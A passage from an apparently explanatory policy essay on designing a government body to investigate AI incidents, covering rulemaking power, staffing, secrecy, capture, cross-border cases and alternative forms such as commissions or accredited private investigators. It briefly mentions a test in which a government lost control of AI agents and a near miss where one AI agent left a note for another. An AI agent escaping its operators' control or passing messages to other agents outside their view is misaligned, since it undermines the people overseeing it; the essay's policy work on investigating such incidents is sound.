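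Expensive changes would be harder, because a developer that adopted a costly safeguard might lose business to competitors that did not. Only a rule that applied to all of them would work, so the body would need a federal agency that could make such a rule on its recommendation. One candidate is CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, which a pending bill would establish in law, according to ArcaMax. CAISI would need the power to make rules before it could fill the FAA's role. Until some agency has that power, these recommendations would have to go to Congress, which usually takes years to act.

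#### Scarce talent

A government body could not match the salaries at AI companies, and its most experienced people would keep getting job offers. But it would need only about 40 investigators, and the UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people who do this work well. The body could also borrow specialists from universities and groups such as METR for a single case, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

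AI models can do much of the reading, but METR's trouble with them suggests this would save less skilled labour than it first appears. If the body could not fill its posts, it should investigate fewer incidents rather than produce superficial reports on all of them.

#### Trade secrets and state secrets

NetChoice, a technology industry group, supports the CAISI bill in general but objects to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Patrick Hedger, its policy director, said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that these could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. This worry would be more justified for an investigation body, because it would see training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and taking away only what they needed, but some risk would remain because they could remember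 what they had read.

State secrets are harder to handle, because a government can use them to hide its own mistakes. The 9/11 Commission published its report without redactions, but it had great political support and members with security clearances. An AI body would need permanent clearances for some of its staff and a fixed procedure for declassifying its reports.

#### Capture

A body can also grow too close to the companies it investigates. Its staff would depend on a few developers for expertise and perhaps for their next jobs. The cost estimate includes computing partly so that the body would not need free credits from a company under investigation. The body could also publish dissents by its own staff and invite victims' experts to take part. These measures would help, but conflict-of-interest rules can do little about an investigator who comes to share the developers' outlook.

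#### When the government is the operator

Government agencies run AI agents too, and the UK institute's test shows that they can lose control of those agents. The statute should cover civilian agencies on the same terms as companies. Military systems are harder to cover. If an incident affected civilians, the body should at least be able to investigate the civilian side, much as the NTSB investigated a collision with an Army helicopter. Purely military incidents would probably stay with the armed forces, which would leave an important gap.

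#### Incidents that cross borders

An AI agent in California can damage a company in France through a server in Ireland. In aviation, Annex 13 determines which country leads an investigation, usually the one where the crash happened. Other countries with a stake, such as the one that built the aircraft, can send representatives.

Copying this rule would be awkward, because the place where an AI agent does harm may have none of the important evidence. It would make more sense for the developer's country to lead, with representatives from the countries where the victims are. But France, for example, might not trust an American investigation of an American company, so those representatives should see the evidence themselves and be able to publish a dissent. The United States, Britain and the EU could begin with an agreement among themselves, though a treaty that included China would be more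 valuable and much harder to get.

### Other forms of investigation

A standing body is not the best choice for every case.

| Form | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing body | Collects near misses, starts quickly and follows up for years | Can develop a backlog or lose its members |
| Temporary commission | Examines a national disaster, including the government's part in it | Starts late and disbands before anyone carries out its recommendations |
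| Unit inside a regulator | Turns findings into binding rules | May have to criticise its own employer |
| Accredited private investigators | Supply scarce skills at short notice | Depend on the companies that hire them |

A temporary commission would be better than a standing body after a catastrophe, when the public would want to know what the president had been told. It could also investigate the standing body if that body had ignored warnings. It would be of little use for near misses, because no government would appoint a commission to investigate something like one AI agent leaving a note for another.

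A unit inside a regulator would be cheaper to set up, and it would not have to persuade another agency to act. Ortega cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which started a research programme after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and used it to write new fire safety rules. Those rules came out in 1980, so even an agency that acts on its own findings can take five years to issue new rules.

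Private investigators have the best chance of starting soon. Under *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside organisations would audit developers and judge whether they handle catastrophic risks adequately. The same organisations could also investigate incidents, which is a different task. If developers could choose which licensed firm investigated them, firms known for asking awkward questions would lose business. A public body should therefore assign the investigator and pay for the work, perhaps from a levy on all developers.

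These forms can be combined. A small standing body could receive every report, investigate the most important incidents itself, and assign others to accredited organisations under its own legal powers. This would ease the staff shortage without handing control to the companies. Congress would still need to appoint a commission after a catastrophe.

In the meantime, developers could improve METR's voluntary model by agreeing to the terms of an investigation before the next incident. A contract could settle the scope, the limits on redaction and the right to run the models involved. A company would find it easier to accept generous terms before it had an incident it might want to conceal.
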